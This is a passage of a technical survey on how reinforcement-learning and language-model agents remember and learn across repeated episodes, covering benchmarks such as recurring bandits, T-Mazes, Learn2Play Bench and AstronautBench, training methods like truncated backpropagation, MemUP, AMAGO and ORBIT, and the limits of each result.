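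Elawady and colleagues also filled the agent's memory with recorded shortest paths to various objects in place of its own experience. With 16 of these recordings, the agent succeeded about 5% more often than after 16 episodes of its own. Its own exploration was therefore less useful than the recordings, although it had never trained on that kind of experience.

### Tasks that come back

In all of these tests the agent stays with one task until the trial ends and then forgets it. *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) instead tests agents on tasks that return after other tasks. In each episode the agent makes ten pulls on a bandit with ten arms, one of which gives a reward 90% of the time and the others 10%. Each bandit problem comes with a "barcode" of ten binary digits, and over 100 episodes the agent meets ten different problems ten times each, in random order. An agent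 that recognises a barcode can go straight to the winning arm it found before, but the barcode itself doesn't reveal which arm that is.

On average, the same problem returns after about nine episodes, or 92 pulls. This gap is short compared with the 32,000 steps of a ReLIC trial, but the pulls in between belong to other problems with other winning arms. The agent therefore has to remember up to ten different answers and retrieve the one that fits the current problem.

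Ritter and colleagues gave an LSTM agent an external memory for this. At the end of each episode, the agent saves the LSTM's internal values $c$ under the current barcode. When a similar barcode appears, it retrieves the closest match, $c^{\text{old}}$, and adds it to the usual update through a third gate, $r_t$:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t + r_t\,c^{\text{old}}$$

The agent restores the state it was in when it last left the problem, so it can continue from there. When the researchers instead supplied the retrieved values as ordinary inputs, performance dropped to chance. They attribute this to the large number of noisy inputs, which made it hard for the network to learn to use the last action and reward.

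In a harder version, a handwritten character replaces the barcode, and the agent sees a different drawing of it each time. With its weights frozen, the agent lost less reward each time the same character reappeared. An agent without the external memory did as well as standard bandit algorithms the first time it saw a character, but it never improved when the character reappeared.

The researchers also tried a small navigation task. The agent searches a 4×4 grid for a hidden goal, restarts from a random position each time it finds the goal, and has 20 steps to reach it as often as possible. They calculated the highest average reward that any agent could earn without remembering earlier episodes, and their agent significantly exceeded it. This is stronger evidence of memory than a comparison with another trained agent, which may have trained badly. In all the examples they show, the agent took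 one of the shortest routes to the goal by its second encounter with a barcode.

The choice of baselines is the weaker point. Ritter and colleagues reset every agent's LSTM values after each episode, so their results show that memory across episodes is necessary but not that it has to be external. An LSTM that kept its values for all 100 episodes might have learned to store ten answers without external memory. The task also makes recognition easy, because the agent receives the barcode separately from everything else. The researchers point out that an agent may be able to recognise a familiar maze only after walking through several corridors.

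### How far each test makes an agent remember

The table compares each trial's length with the rough distance, estimated from the test's design, between learning something and needing it again.

| Test | Trial | Distance from one use to the next | Effect of removing memory across episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | 10 episodes, about 4,500 steps | about one episode | not reported |
| XLand 2.0 | up to 13 episodes, later over 30 minutes | about one episode | only an agent trained on single episodes, with the same first score |
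| ML10, held-out families | 25 episodes, 12,500 steps | one episode or less | success of about 30%, down from over 50% |
| PointMaze | 10 episodes, up to 5,000 steps | one episode for the goal, up to nine for a dead end | almost no success early in training |
| Object search in a house | 15 to 175 episodes, up to 64,000 steps | about 20 episodes for the same target | no improvement during the trial |
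| Recurring bandits | 100 episodes, 1,000 pulls | about nine episodes, with other tasks in between | no improvement on later meetings |

In the first four tests, a successful agent uses what it has learned in nearly every episode, so it usually has to remember it for only about one episode at a time. For instance, once AdA has found the right pair of objects, it combines them again in every later episode, so it never has to remember the solution for more than about 300 steps between uses.

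The house search requires the longest memory. If all 20 object types are equally likely to be the target, the same target returns after 20 episodes on average, or about 8,000 steps at the roughly 400 steps per episode in the 32,000-step test. The robot may pass the object before then, which would shorten the interval. The researchers could use its camera recordings to measure by how much.

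## Why long dependencies are hard to learn

After training in short corridors, ELMUR could keep a cue for a million steps. Learning from a reward that arrives thousands of steps after the cue is much harder, even when the agent's memory could easily hold the cue.

### Fading gradients

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the result. For recurrent networks, the usual way to compute gradients is backpropagation through time, which starts at the end of a sequence and works backwards one step at a time. To find how the hidden state at step $t$ affected the one at step $T$, it multiplies one derivative for every step in between:

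$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{t+2}}{\partial h_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}$$

If the gradient is multiplied by 0.99 at every step, 37% of it is left after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. If it is multiplied by 1.01 instead, it grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues note in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) that the gates in LSTMs and GRUs reduce the fading, and that researchers often cap gradients to stop them exploding. But the gates are probably often neither fully open nor fully closed, so some of the gradient is still lost.

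A very reliable memory can make the problem worse. In the switch-like memory described earlier, each step near either stable value multiplies the gradient by about 0.58, which leaves only 0.002% after 20 steps. The gradient shrinks because it measures the effect of small changes, which the switch cancels. Such a network can hold a cue perfectly while the gradient provides almost no information about how to write the cue to memory.

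Le and colleagues prove a related result for memories that multiply each stored value by a factor at every step. If the factor never changes and isn't 1, the gradient eventually vanishes or explodes. In their own design, the factors depend on the input, and their average product stays close to 1 under certain assumptions. But this doesn't guarantee a stable gradient. If each factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average product is exactly 1, but a typical product after 100 steps is less than a millionth. Rare, enormous products keep the average at 1. Such products do occur, so Le and colleagues cap their gradients.

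Attention largely avoids this problem, because it links the decision at the junction directly to the record of the cue.

### Truncated backpropagation

Backpropagation through time also has to store the network's activations for every step it covers. Stepleton and colleagues say this can take too much memory beyond a few hundred steps when observations are large, and that waiting for a long sequence before each update slows learning. Researchers therefore usually cut the sequence into pieces and train on each piece separately, a method called truncated backpropagation through time. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as the standard way to train recurrent agents.

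The hidden state still passes from one piece to the next, but the gradient doesn't pass back, because the method discards it at each cut (*Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models*, 2026). In a corridor of 1,000 steps cut into pieces of 100, the gradient from a wrong turn can change how the network reads its memory at the junction, but not how it stores the cue at the start. The agent can learn the task only if its memory happens to keep the cue anyway, as the frozen random networks did over moderate delays.

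*Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* isolates the effect of truncation. Its agents update their weights after every step, so truncated gradients reach back only one step. With these gradients, a GRU and a simpler recurrent network both collapsed on MemoryChain at delays beyond 16 steps. With exact gradients, the simpler network stayed near the maximum score up to 48 steps and weakened at 64. Only the gradient calculation differed, so truncation must have caused the simpler network's earlier failure.

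The exact method, real-time recurrent learning, carries the gradient forwards along with the hidden state instead of working backwards. For recurrent weights $\psi$ and the update $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t; \psi)$, it computes

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \psi} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{t-1}}{\partial \psi}.$$

With $n$ fully connected units, the computation per step grows as $n^4$. The simpler network is practical to train because each unit connects only to itself, so the computation is proportional to the number of weights. Exact gradients can still vanish, and they become slightly out of date as the weights change during the episode.

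Sorokin and colleagues had earlier found a way around long gradients with MemUP. It links the memory state $m_t$ directly to the outcome $y_k$ of a later, hard-to-predict step $k$, where the observation is $x_k$, by minimising

$$-\log q(y_k \mid m_t, x_k),$$

where $q$ is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. At the cue, the network learns to store it. At the next step, the network starts from a memory that contains the cue and learns not to lose it. The gradient never has to travel the length of the corridor.

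One experiment compared MemUP with ordinary training in T-Mazes of 100 and 1,000 steps, training on pieces of 1 to 100 steps at a time. Ordinary training never learned a dependency longer than its pieces. Predicting the outcome at a random later step worked for dependencies up to about twice the length of a piece, while MemUP worked at every piece length tested, including single steps.

MemUP's weakness is that it can select random events for the memory to predict, because they are also hard to predict. When the researchers added 19 points with random rewards and had the memory predict one event per update, no run learned the task within 45,000 updates. Most runs succeeded when the memory predicted two or three events per update.

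### The cost of attention

A transformer that can read its whole history compares every step with itself and all earlier steps, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons for $n$ steps. The table covers one attention head, which does one set of comparisons. The last column assumes a standard layer with vectors of 256 numbers.

| Steps | Comparisons | Relative to 500 steps | Storage for the results | Attention's share of the layer's computation |
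|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 125,250 | 1 | 0.5 MB | 14% |
| 5,000 | 12,502,500 | 100 | 50 MB | 62% |
| 64,000 | 2,048,032,000 | about 16,350 | 8.2 GB | 95% |

At 500 steps, comparisons between steps make up less than half of the layer's computation, so a short benchmark hardly shows the problem. A 64,000-step trial is 128 times as long but requires over 16,000 times as many comparisons. Training repeats this work many times, especially with ReLIC's partial updates, which reprocess the trial so far.

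Software can avoid storing all the results by working through them in blocks, but it still has to make the comparisons. Grigsby and colleagues used such software for AMAGO, but their graphics processor ran out of memory at about 10,000 steps.

### Few independent samples

A long trial contains many steps but only one hidden task. In the T-Maze, 10 million training steps provide 200,000 cues if each episode lasts 50 steps, about 6,700 if it lasts 1,500, and 1,000 if it lasts 10,000. The same number of steps would cover 156 trials of 64,000 steps.

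Exploration can further reduce the number of useful episodes. Suppose one wrong move in the corridor leaves too little time to reach the goal, and the agent chooses 1% of its moves at random from four directions. It would complete a 99-move corridor in nearly half of its episodes, but a 999-move corridor in only about one in 1,850.

Without adjustments, a very long T-Maze partly tests whether the agent can walk in a straight line while it explores. Grigsby and colleagues ran into this problem in their longest T-Mazes, so they kept random moves mostly to the beginning and end of each episode, where there was something to learn, and changed the penalty for mistakes.

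### Remembering a cue and learning to look for it

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) separates the difficulty of remembering something from that of learning which action led to a reward. A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that determines its actions. Its credit-assignment length is the number of future steps whose rewards must be added up before the best action looks better than the others.

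More precisely, let $G_n(h,a)$ be the expected total reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its policy. The credit-assignment length at that point is the smallest $n$ for which some best action $a^*$ satisfies

$$G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a') \quad \text{for every worse action } a'.$$

The length for the whole policy is the largest value it encounters. Ni and colleagues estimated both lengths for many existing tasks and found that tasks meant to measure only one often measured both.

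| Task | Steps per episode | Memory length of the best policy | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencode | 311 | 311 | 1 |
| Memory Maze, 15×15 | 4,000 | long, but hard to quantify | at most 225 |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | 530 |
| Umbrella Length | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the passive T-Maze, the agent starts on the square with the cue. Every step on which it falls behind schedule brings a small penalty, so it quickly learns to walk to the junction, where choosing the correct goal earns a reward of 1. In the active T-Maze, the agent starts one square to the right of the cue and has to step left to see it. The schedule allows time for this detour, so the agent isn't penalized for it, but it gets no reward for it until the final turn. An agent that skips the detour can still score 0.5 on average by guessing.

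Ni and colleagues trained LSTM and transformer agents for up to 10 million steps, with a context that covered the whole episode. The transformer solved the passive version at every length they tried, from 50 to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM began to fail at 250. In the active version, the transformer had an advantage at around 100 steps, but both failed at 250. Adding layers helped at around 100 steps but not at longer lengths. Results were similar in Key-to-Door, where the agent has to pick up a key at the start to open a door at the end, with apples to collect in between.

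In the passive version, the LSTM scored below 0.5, the average for an agent that forgets the cue but walks correctly, so memory wasn't its only problem. The transformer's success in that version didn't extend to Passive Visual Match, a similar task with images. At lengths above 120 steps, it chose the colour it had to remember only slightly more often than the LSTM did, and both stayed close to the one in three expected from guessing. Longer episodes of Passive Visual Match contain more apples, so the reward for remembering the colour makes up less of the total.

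Ni and colleagues attribute the transformer's failure in the active version to credit assignment, because it could remember cues for much longer and could reach the junction. But the active version also gives the agent less practice with the cue. If the agent prefers another first move and makes 1% of its moves at random, it would step left at the start of one episode in 400, or about 100 of the 40,000 episodes in 10 million steps. Seeing the cue also has no value until the agent has learned to use it. The task therefore combines credit assignment with a difficult exploration problem.

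Later work has extended memory more clearly than credit assignment. AMAGO solved the passive version at 10,000 steps but did not significantly improve results on the active one. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) trains an agent to manage what it keeps in a small window. In the passive version, this agent soon matched one whose window covered the whole delay.

Better memory seems to help in some credit-assignment tasks. In *RLBenchNet* (2025), Transformer-XL and two versions of Mamba, a state-space model, did well on DoorKey, where the agent has to fetch a key, while GRUs and LSTMs struggled. Le and colleagues report that their method succeeded on Key-to-Door at 250 and 500 steps, while the other methods they tried learned nothing meaningful.

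A likely reason is that memory can improve the agent's predictions of future reward. If the agent remembers that it has the key, its predicted reward can rise as soon as it picks the key up, which gives that action immediate credit. This works less well in the Active T-Maze, where seeing the cue doesn't raise the expected reward until the agent can use the cue.

### AMAGO and relabelled goals

AMAGO learns off-policy, meaning it can reuse stored experience from earlier versions of itself. It can train on the same long episode many times, which partly makes up for having few long episodes. It trains one transformer on entire sequences in parallel and uses it both to choose actions and to predict rewards.

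The discount factor $\gamma$ also makes long dependencies hard to learn by shrinking distant rewards. Grigsby and colleagues say that unstable training keeps $\gamma$ at 0.99 or below in nearly all similar methods. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.004% of its value, compared with 37% at 0.999. AMAGO trains on many discount factors at once, so it can learn from near rewards while it is still learning to predict distant ones. It usually chooses actions using a discount factor of at least 0.999.

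On nine POPGym tasks that depend heavily on recall, AMAGO scored 0.999, while the GRU that led the original ranking scored 0.19. The best and worst earlier results set the scale for these scores. A version without several of AMAGO's changes collapsed during training on nine of 39 tasks.

AMAGO also learns from failed attempts by changing the goal afterwards. If the instruction was to visit A, B and C but the agent visited A, D and E, AMAGO can replay the episode as if the instruction had been to visit A, D and E. This turns a mostly failed attempt into a successful one, so the agent learns how to reach places before it has managed to reach the ones it was asked for.

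Relabelling made a large difference when rewards were rare. AMAGO could learn without it in a 15×15 maze, but in a 30×30 maze it was crucial. In Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, the agent could not complete advanced goals if it relabelled only one goal at a time. When it relabelled whole sequences of goals, it could repeat the steps it had mastered and then explore from there.

Relabelling requires a task with other goals the agent could have pursued. It isn't an obvious solution to the Active T-Maze, where the reward depends on a cue the agent may never have seen.

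### State-space models that can reset

State-space models have a fixed-size memory like a recurrent network, but they can process a training sequence in parallel. Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, adapted one called S5. Its hidden state follows the linear rule

$$x_n = A x_{n-1} + b_n,$$

where $b_n$ depends on the input. Two steps in a row can be combined into one:

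$$x_{n+1} = A^2 x_{n-1} + (A b_n + b_{n+1}).$$

A computer can combine many neighbouring steps at the same time, then combine the results, and so on. With enough processors, the time needed grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

Training sequences often contain the end of one episode and the start of another, and the original S5 had no way to clear its memory between them. Lu and colleagues added a reset flag to each step. When the calculation combines two parts of a sequence and the later part contains a reset, it drops everything from the earlier part. The result is still the same however the steps are grouped, so the calculation can still run in parallel. For meta-RL, the flag has to mark the start of each new task instead of each new episode.

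Lu and colleagues' S5 model scored 0.91 on hard Repeat Previous, compared with −0.46 for their GRU and 0.191 for the best design in the 2023 comparison. It also ran over six times as fast as the GRU on POPGym. However, Lu and colleagues matched the number of weights but not the size of the memory, so S5 could carry more information than the 2023 designs. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from easier training.

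In another experiment, agents played a version of CartPole in which the observations and actions were scrambled in a new way for each trial. The agents trained on 16 episodes per trial and were tested on 32. S5 continued to do well beyond the training length, while the GRU did not. The task required agents to adapt over many episodes, but each episode gave them new evidence about the scrambling, so they may not have needed to remember the earliest ones.

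### Memo and its summaries

In the main experiments of *Memo*, the agent replaces the full record of each segment of about 256 steps with 32 summary tokens. It keeps all its summaries, so a later decision can draw directly on an early summary. During training, the gradient can also pass directly from that decision back to the early summary.

The T-Maze experiment compared this with a recurrent version that passes only its newest summaries to the next segment. In a corridor of 2,000 steps, the recurrent version took ten times as long to reach a perfect score and never held it for three checkpoints in a row. With segments of 256 steps, it would have had to carry the cue through only about eight rewrites. Even a few updates can make it much harder to learn to retain a fact.

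In an object search task like ReLIC's, the agents trained on 4,096 steps and were tested on 32,000. Memo's success rate was 7.5% higher on average than that of a transformer that kept full records. By the end, Memo's stored context was 51.8 MB, compared with 546.5 MB for the full-record transformer, and Memo made decisions about twice as fast. Memo's summaries may not explain the whole difference in success, because the two agents encoded positions differently and only the full-record transformer had an attention sink.

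Both agents improved for about 10,000 steps and then got worse. Memo did better when it dropped its oldest summaries and kept a context equivalent to about 6,000 steps. The older summaries apparently hurt its performance, probably because it had never trained with so many.

Another experiment truncated the gradients so that they reached only the summaries from the previous two segments. The agent then improved much less over the first several thousand steps than when gradients reached all the summaries. The advantage of full gradients disappeared after about 16,000 steps, far beyond the training length.

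Memo makes fewer attention comparisons than a full transformer, but the number still grows with the square of the trial's length. At 64,000 steps, Memo would have 8,000 summary tokens and need about an eighth as many comparisons. With the same number of comparisons as a full transformer, it could handle a trial only about 2.8 times as long.

### What a failed long test can mean

An agent may fail a long test because its memory can't hold a fact it needs. In *Decision Titan*, a Decision Transformer failed a T-Maze whose cue was just outside its context window. No amount of training could have helped, because the agent had no other memory. The same kind of agent solved the task once it had a memory that could carry information past the window.

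Training may also have failed to teach the agent to store the fact. The recurrent network in the MemoryChain experiment had the same memory with truncated and exact gradients, but it learned to use that memory at 48 steps only with exact gradients. Changing only the training can reveal such a failure, as it did when RL² learned to imitate the Gittins index.

An agent may also fail because it never discovered that the fact mattered. In the Active T-Maze, an agent that doesn't step left never sees the cue, so we can't judge its memory from its failure at the junction. Comparing its results with those from the passive version at the same length shows whether the agent can remember the cue once it has seen it.

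To separate exploration problems from credit assignment problems, researchers could force the agent to step left in half of its training episodes, then let it choose freely in the test. If it learns to look for the cue, the original problem was probably a lack of exploration. If it uses the cue after a forced step but doesn't choose to look for it, it has learned to remember the cue but not that looking for it is worthwhile.

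## What language-model agents remember and learn over repeated attempts

Most of the agents described so far began training with random weights, but a language-model agent starts with a network already trained on a large amount of text. Its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so it has to carry what it learns from one episode to the next as text.

The simplest method is to leave the transcript of earlier episodes in the model's context, where the model has to find the relevant lines itself. The model can instead write notes, which are much shorter. But a mistaken note can mislead the model in every later episode, and the model can't check the note once the transcript is gone.

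Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, compare six arrangements:

- no memory between episodes
- full transcripts, dropping the oldest when space runs out
- Reflexion, which writes down lessons after each episode
- ReasoningBank, which turns each success or failure into a few reusable lessons
- Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which saves step-by-step procedures from successful episodes only
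- EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's guiding prompt, and a program that tracks the state of the game, between episodes

The first arrangement is the control for memory across episodes.

Many agents also run inside a harness, the software that passes the model its observations, carries out its actions and manages its context. A harness such as OpenCode provides files and a command line, so the model can choose what to write down and when to look it up.

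### What the model already knows

In the meta-RL experiments, the weights stored what the tasks had in common, and the memory stored what was specific to the current task. A pretrained model's weights may also store those specifics. If such a model solves a published game on its third attempt, it may have learned from the first two attempts or from a walkthrough in its training data. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent answered 45.5% of questions about an object it never reached, roughly the same share as it answered without any images.

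Comparing later episodes with the first removes part of this problem, because knowledge the model can use from the start also raises its first score. But a clue in the first episode may be enough for the model to recognise a familiar game and recall the rest of the rules. Its score then rises as if it had learned all the rules from experience, although it only had to remember the clue from one episode to the next.

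Li and colleagues try to prevent this by inventing rules, some deliberately perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion instead of hard work doing so. Another approach is to state the rules and hide only a random detail, such as a code or a map, which the model can't have read about. Yu and Tian use a published game but require the agent to show where in its own play it found each answer.

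Even when a game's rules are invented, the model still has general knowledge about how to investigate. In Model Auditor, a Learn2Play game where the agent must predict the outputs of a hidden machine, one agent wrote a program to fit the machine's coefficients and then used Gaussian elimination to check whether another solution was possible. The agent had not learned this method in the game, but using it well is arguably part of what the benchmark should measure.

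### Training a model to use its earlier attempts

The ORBIT method from *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (February 2026) trains Qwen3 models on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and a simplified blackjack. Each trial has three episodes of the same game instance, and its reward is the number of episodes the model wins.

For each instance, the model plays four separate trials. Training compares each trial's reward $R_k$ with the average of the four:

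$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4} R_j$$

If $A_k$ is positive, every action in that trial becomes more likely, including an exploratory guess in an episode the model lost. This credits exploration for later wins without identifying which action caused them. It also rewards pointless actions in the same trial, which matters less when trials are short.

ORBIT's trials are very short. No training game allows more than ten steps per episode, and the two test games, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, allow nine and three steps respectively. The researchers limited each trial to three episodes because the whole transcript, including the model's reasoning, had to fit in 32,768 tokens. A maze trial therefore has at most 27 moves and a Mastermind trial at most nine guesses. ORBIT tests whether a model can use a short record, but it provides little evidence about memory over thousands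 of steps.

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's third-episode success rates on 256 instances of each game. The control trained on the same five games, but its reward came from single episodes.

| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Single episodes | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The Mastermind result is strong evidence of memory across episodes, because no agent without it could score that high. The code has three different digits from 1 to 6, which gives 120 possibilities, and every guess gets one of nine replies. The first reply narrows the code down to a group of 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 18, 18, 27 or 36 possibilities. With two guesses left, an agent can win for at most one code per reply to its second guess, so for at most nine codes in any group. The total is

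$$1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 57,$$

so an agent that starts afresh can win at most 57 times in 120, or 47.5%. ORBIT's 59% is well above that. It is also far from perfect, because the six guesses in the first two episodes are more than enough for a careful player to find the code.

In the maze, the researchers counted how many new cells the agent visited after a failure. ORBIT's agent averaged 4.69 new cells in the second episode, compared with 4.11 for the control and 1.64 for the untrained model. Ordinary training therefore accounts for most of the increase in exploration.

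Larger models gained more, mainly in the later episodes, and the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2's average across the two games. To compare model sizes, the researchers chose the checkpoint of each model with the highest third-episode success on the test games themselves, which probably inflates ORBIT's results a little. The GPT-5.2 version dates from December 2025, so the match shows how much a small model can gain from this training but not how it compares with the best models now.

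LaMer, which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, uses a similar trial but adds notes. The agent gets up to three attempts and stops when it succeeds. After each failure it writes a reflection, and by default later attempts can draw on both the old transcripts and the reflections. An action in episode $n$ gets credit for the return that follows it in that episode, $g^{(n)}_t$, and for the full returns of later episodes:

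$$G^{(n)}_t = g^{(n)}_t + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}_0$$

With the usual setting of $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0.6$, a success two episodes later counts for 36% of its value. Training also rewards each reflection according to how the next attempt goes, so the model learns what is worth writing down.

Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on Minesweeper and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved within one, two and three attempts. The ordinary RL agent in the table is the strongest of four they trained, each with the same number of episodes per update as LaMer.

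| Game and attempts allowed | Reflexion, no training | Ordinary RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, one | 6.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Sokoban, two | 9.8 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Sokoban, three | 12.1 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper, one | 5.5 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| Minesweeper, two | 7.2 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| Minesweeper, three | 9.8 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop, one | 2.7 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| WebShop, two | 3.3 | 74.6 | 84.4 |
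| WebShop, three | 3.5 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

These scores are cumulative, unlike ORBIT's, so they can rise without any memory. If an agent had an independent 44.1% chance of solving each Minesweeper board on every attempt, it would solve 83% of boards within three attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's agent varied its actions more than the ordinary RL agent did, which would have helped it even if it had forgotten its earlier attempts.

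Better evidence comes from varying what the agent carries from one attempt to the next. With transcripts alone, it succeeded within three attempts 34.8% of the time in Sokoban, 69.5% in Minesweeper and 89.3% in WebShop. With reflections alone, the rates were 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%, higher than with both together. Sokoban hides nothing from the player, so the reflections there presumably helped the agent avoid repeating a plan that had failed.

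LaMer was tested mostly on new instances of games it had trained on, an easier test of generalisation than ORBIT's new games. On two kinds of household task that it had not trained on, it succeeded 81.0% and 50.2% of the time, against 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. Training took about twice as long because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead reward the improvement from each episode to the next, which emphasises the final episode. They report 100% on WebShop, against 70.3% for LaMer in their own tests.

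### Twenty games with unfamiliar rules

Learn2Play Bench (October 2026) tests models without training them further. At each step, a game describes the situation in text and lists the valid actions. Ten of the twenty games repeat the same instance in every episode. The other ten change the characters, menus or layouts but keep the rule, so the agent has to remember the rule and not just the moves that worked. Five hard games last ten episodes each, and the other fifteen last five. Every agent played three independent trials of each game.

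A score of 100 equals the game's reference score, which is usually the best possible score. In the hard games, the gain is the average score of the last three episodes minus the average of the first three. The other games use two episodes at each end. The hard games count three times as much as the others. All 11 models in the table used OpenCode. The figures after ± are standard deviations between trials.

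| Model | Best episode | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 ± 3.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 ± 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 ± 3.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 ± 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 ± 5.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 ± 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 ± 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 ± 3.9 |
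| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 ± 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 ± 3.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 ± 3.9 |

Every model improved. Qwen 3.8 Max had the largest gain, but its lead over the next few models is within the noise.

The harness mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.6-SOL's best-episode score rose from 57.0 in OpenCode to 74.3 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and its gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2. Opus 5's best-episode score rose from 74.5 to 81.8 in Claude Code. A low score in one harness doesn't show that the model can't do better.

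Li and colleagues tested the six memory arrangements with three of the models. This table shows the gains:

| Memory between episodes | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Full transcripts | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Reflexion | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| EvoTest | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| AWM | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

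Without memory, the performance of two models stayed level, as expected if the episodes are equally hard. The drop for Opus 5 has no obvious explanation. AWM did little better than no memory, perhaps because it saves nothing from failed episodes, which are common when the agent doesn't know the rules.

Li and colleagues emphasise that raw transcripts can beat more elaborate methods, which was clearest with Kimi K3. With Opus 5, however, EvoTest had the highest average score (51.3, against 48.2 for transcripts) and cost less per episode (\$1.17, against \$3.09). LaMer's better results with reflections don't contradict the finding about transcripts, because LaMer trained the model to write useful reflections, while the methods tested here only prompt for them.

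The gain also does not capture anything a method achieves early on. With Kimi K3, EvoTest averaged 48.0, as high as full transcripts and far above the 31.9 without memory, but its gain was only 1.8. Most of its advantage must have appeared within the first two or three episodes.

To test how well agents carry a rule to a new instance, the researchers also ran the ten games whose instance normally changes with the instance held fixed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.90 points per episode when the instance stayed the same and by 2.23 when it changed, so much of what it learned apparently applied only to the instance it had played. Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points, a difference too small to mean much with three trials.

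The study also included 21 to 30 college students per game. The best student in each game averaged 84.3 on the best-episode measure, higher than any agent, but this compares the best of more than 20 people with the average of three trials by one agent. The average student scored 43.6, below every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode. The students could not use code or AI tools, while several agents could write programs.

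### Eight loops in *Outer Wilds*

AstronautBench (November 2026) uses *Outer Wilds*, a commercial game that already works like a meta-RL trial. The player explores a small solar system until its sun explodes, about 22 minutes after the start. Everything then resets except the player's knowledge, which lets them reach new places. For example, an electrical layer blocks the core of one planet until the player learns that jellyfish insulate against electricity and that a player can travel inside one.

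The agent sees images from the game, which pauses while it thinks. It either writes its own gamepad inputs or hands the action to a small controller network trained on five hours of human play. After each action, it adds what it has learned to a knowledge base. Each record names an object, states a fact about it and cites the frames that support that fact. The agent can later look up the records on any object, but it never changes or deletes a record.

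After every loop, the agent answers 164 questions that Yu and Tian wrote from the game's fan wiki. It must cite the frames and the location where it found each answer, or say it lacks evidence. An answer counts as grounded if it is correct and the cited evidence supports it. The two models under test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, also judged the answers, so the table gives a range where they disagreed.

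| | GPT-6.1 Sol, knowledge base | GPT-6.1 Sol, no knowledge base | Gemini 4 Argon, knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places reached | 57 | 47 | 30 |
| Rumour facts revealed | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Correct answers after loop 1 | 14.6% | not tested | 0.6% |
| Correct answers after loop 8 | 26.8% | not tested | 7.9–8.5% |
| Grounded answers after loop 8 | 15.9–18.3% | not tested | 3.7–6.7% |

Rumour facts are short entries that the game adds to the ship's log when the player learns about a place. GPT-6.1 Sol revealed all nine by the end of the third loop. In the next five loops, its count of places rose from 44 to 57 and its knowledge base grew from 618 records to 1,046, but it revealed no new rumour facts.

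Each column comes from a single run, so the differences may be partly luck. The agent without a knowledge base could still ask for frames from earlier loops, so its run is not a memoryless control. Yu and Tian told only the agents with a knowledge base about the questions, which may have changed how they explored. The difference between 57 and 47 places therefore doesn't measure how much the knowledge base helped.

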